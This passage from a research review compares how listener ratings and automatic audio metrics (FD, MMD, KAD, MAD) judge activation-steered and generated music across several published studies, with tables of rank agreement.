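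The three activation-steering methods led on seamless edits. Localized CAA had the highest mean rating (3.32), followed by localized AUSteer (3.24) and localized SAE steering (3.22). SAE steering came first by area under the curve, but the listeners' ratings give little reason to prefer either order. If the 1,279 ratings are single answers spread evenly over the 14 versions and three questions, each mean averages about 30 ratings. With a standard deviation of 1, its standard error would be about 0.18, larger than the 0.10 gap between first and third place.

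The benefit of localizing CAA is clearer. On seamless edits, listeners preferred the localized version in 47% of comparisons and the version applied to all layers in 15%, and the rest were ties. This agrees with the automatic comparison, where localized CAA had the larger area for all nine concepts. Text Embeddings also did badly both on the automatic metrics and with listeners.

Differences in audio quality were smaller. Staniszewski and colleagues suggest that most methods sound about equally clean to listeners once the concept is present. For every method, the localized version was preferred or tied for audio quality.

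These results support using the automatic metrics as a rough guide to which steering method is better. They are less useful for deciding whether steering reduces quality, because the published ratings compare steering methods with one another and not with unsteered clips. If every method made the music slightly worse, all of them could still receive similar ratings. Listeners also did not rate Concept Sliders, which ranked second by CLAP.

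Even a question about quality may be too broad. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang and colleagues asked listeners which of two clips had better fidelity (cleaner sound) and which had better musicality. The two answers matched in only 61% of pairs. Steering toward a note could leave the recording clean but make the melody clash with its accompaniment, and a single quality rating would mix the two effects.

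### How well FD agrees with listeners on music

The second premise would be stronger if small distances usually went with good ratings. Huang and colleagues tested this with MusicPrefs, a set of 2,520 comparisons between clips from seven open music generators. Listeners did not see the prompts, so they could judge only the sound. Huang and colleagues ranked the generators by these preferences and separately by FD from the real recordings in FMA-Pop.

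The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between FD and the listeners' rankings was 0.14 with both VGGish and CLAP embeddings. FD ordered 12 of the 21 pairs of generators as the listeners did, while guessing would match them on 10 or 11. MAD, a divergence that Huang and colleagues propose, matched the listeners on 17 pairs (τ = 0.62). It groups embeddings from the music encoder MERT into clusters and compares how the two sets are distributed among them.

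Grötschla and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about FD. They generated 6,000 clips with 12 models, including the commercial services Suno and Udio. More than 2,500 participants made 15,600 comparisons, half about preference and half about how well the clips matched the text. Of the five encoders, the music-trained CLAP checkpoint produced the FD scores that agreed best with listeners' preferences.

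Their published scores can be converted into the same kind of count. One pair of models is left out because listeners rated them equally.

| Study | Encoder for FD | Pairs in the same order as listeners' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | VGGish | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Huang and colleagues | CLAP | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Grötschla and colleagues | VGGish | 42 of 65 (65%) |
| Grötschla and colleagues | CLAP trained on music | 56 of 65 (86%) |

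The conflict is only a little due to Grötschla and colleagues including commercial models that were much better than the rest and therefore easy to rank. Without Suno and Udio, FD with the music-trained CLAP still orders 28 of 35 pairs correctly (80%).

The CLAP checkpoint, the reference recordings and the prompts may all have contributed to the difference between the two studies. Huang and colleagues used full sentences as prompts, while Grötschla and colleagues used sets of three tags. The listeners' ratings also differed. Riffusion came last in Huang and colleagues' MusicPrefs but rated slightly above the small and medium versions of MusicGen in the other study, so no metric could rank these systems in a way that matched both groups of listeners.

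Chance could also account for some of the difference. With seven generators, τ for a metric unrelated to preference would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a τ of 0.14 is weak evidence that FD fails and no evidence that it works.

Both studies give more encouraging results for comparisons within one family of models. In MusicPrefs, FD put the large, medium and small versions of MusicGen in the same order as listeners did, with either encoder. All nine of its errors were in comparisons between families. In Grötschla and colleagues' results, FD with the music-trained CLAP also ranked the large version first, as listeners did. A steering study compares outputs of a single model, so FD from real recordings might be more reliable there than its overall correlation suggests. But this evidence comes from only three sizes of one model, and a steered model may fail in different ways from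 a smaller one.

### Whether MMD agrees better than FD

Neither study compared MMD with listeners' preferences. Grötschla and colleagues did not test MMD, and Huang and colleagues tested it only on artificially altered music, where it performed similarly to FD. Its average rank correlation with the degree of alteration was 0.68, against 0.72 for FD. For wrong notes, both correlations were weak, at 0.35 for MMD and 0.44 for FD.

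Direct comparisons of FD and MMD with listeners' ratings come from other kinds of audio. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (Biswas and Villemoes, 2025) used an older test in which 66 listeners rated 24 excerpts of speech, music and mixed material after heavy compression. It computed FD and MMD between each compressed excerpt and its original, with MMD's bandwidth set to the median distance. FD's linear correlation with the ratings was higher than MMD's for nine of the 11 encoders, equal for one and lower for EnCodec.

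Jeong's comparison used sound effects, such as dog barks and footsteps, from nine generators. Chung and colleagues had used the same benchmark to argue that KAD should replace FD. In Jeong's replication, KAD's agreement with listeners depended strongly on which version of the PANNs encoder it used.

| Study | Encoder | Rank correlation, FD | Rank correlation, MMD or KAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Villemoes | CLAP trained on music | 0.88 | 0.80 |
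| Jeong, 9 generators | PANNs (CNN14) | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Jeong, 9 generators | PANNs (WGLM) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Jeong, 63 pairs of generator and sound type | PANNs (CNN14) | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Jeong, 63 pairs of generator and sound type | PANNs (WGLM) | 0.54 | 0.39 |

FD is ahead in every row, though sometimes only slightly, and nine generators are too few to tell whether a gap between 0.80 and 0.73 is real. Both distances match listeners' judgments much less closely on finer comparisons. Jeong attributes KAD's drop to a kernel that cannot resolve small perceptual differences. Sampling error may also contribute, because each of the 63 distances was computed from only 100 generated clips.

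Biswas and Villemoes suggest that FD does better because means and covariances can be estimated more stably than the finer differences that MMD also detects. They found that a very narrow bandwidth hurt MMD's agreement with listeners more than a very wide one did. In Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's tests, MMD detected more statistical changes with a moderately narrow bandwidth. A kernel that detects more changes is therefore not necessarily a better measure of quality, since listeners may not mind those changes.

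How the metrics compare with human ratings remains unsettled for text-to-music models. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* examined five such models using human ratings, MAD and KAD. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the metrics and ratings were inconsistent in a comparison of five systems.

None of these results directly tests the second premise. The preference studies measure distance from real recordings, so a perfect generator would score zero. MusicRFM measures distance from unsteered outputs, so successful steering has to raise the score above zero. Biswas and Villemoes also measured distance from an original, but all the change in their test was damage because compression is supposed to change nothing, whereas some of the change in steering is intended.

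More human ratings are now available than when Zhao and colleagues chose their metrics. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026) uses five public datasets with about 241 hours of rated audio, including MusicPrefs and the clips from Grötschla and colleagues' study. These datasets were built to compare music generators. Testing whether a small FD between steered and unsteered clips predicts little loss of quality would require listeners to rate clips generated from the same prompts without steering and at several steering strengths.
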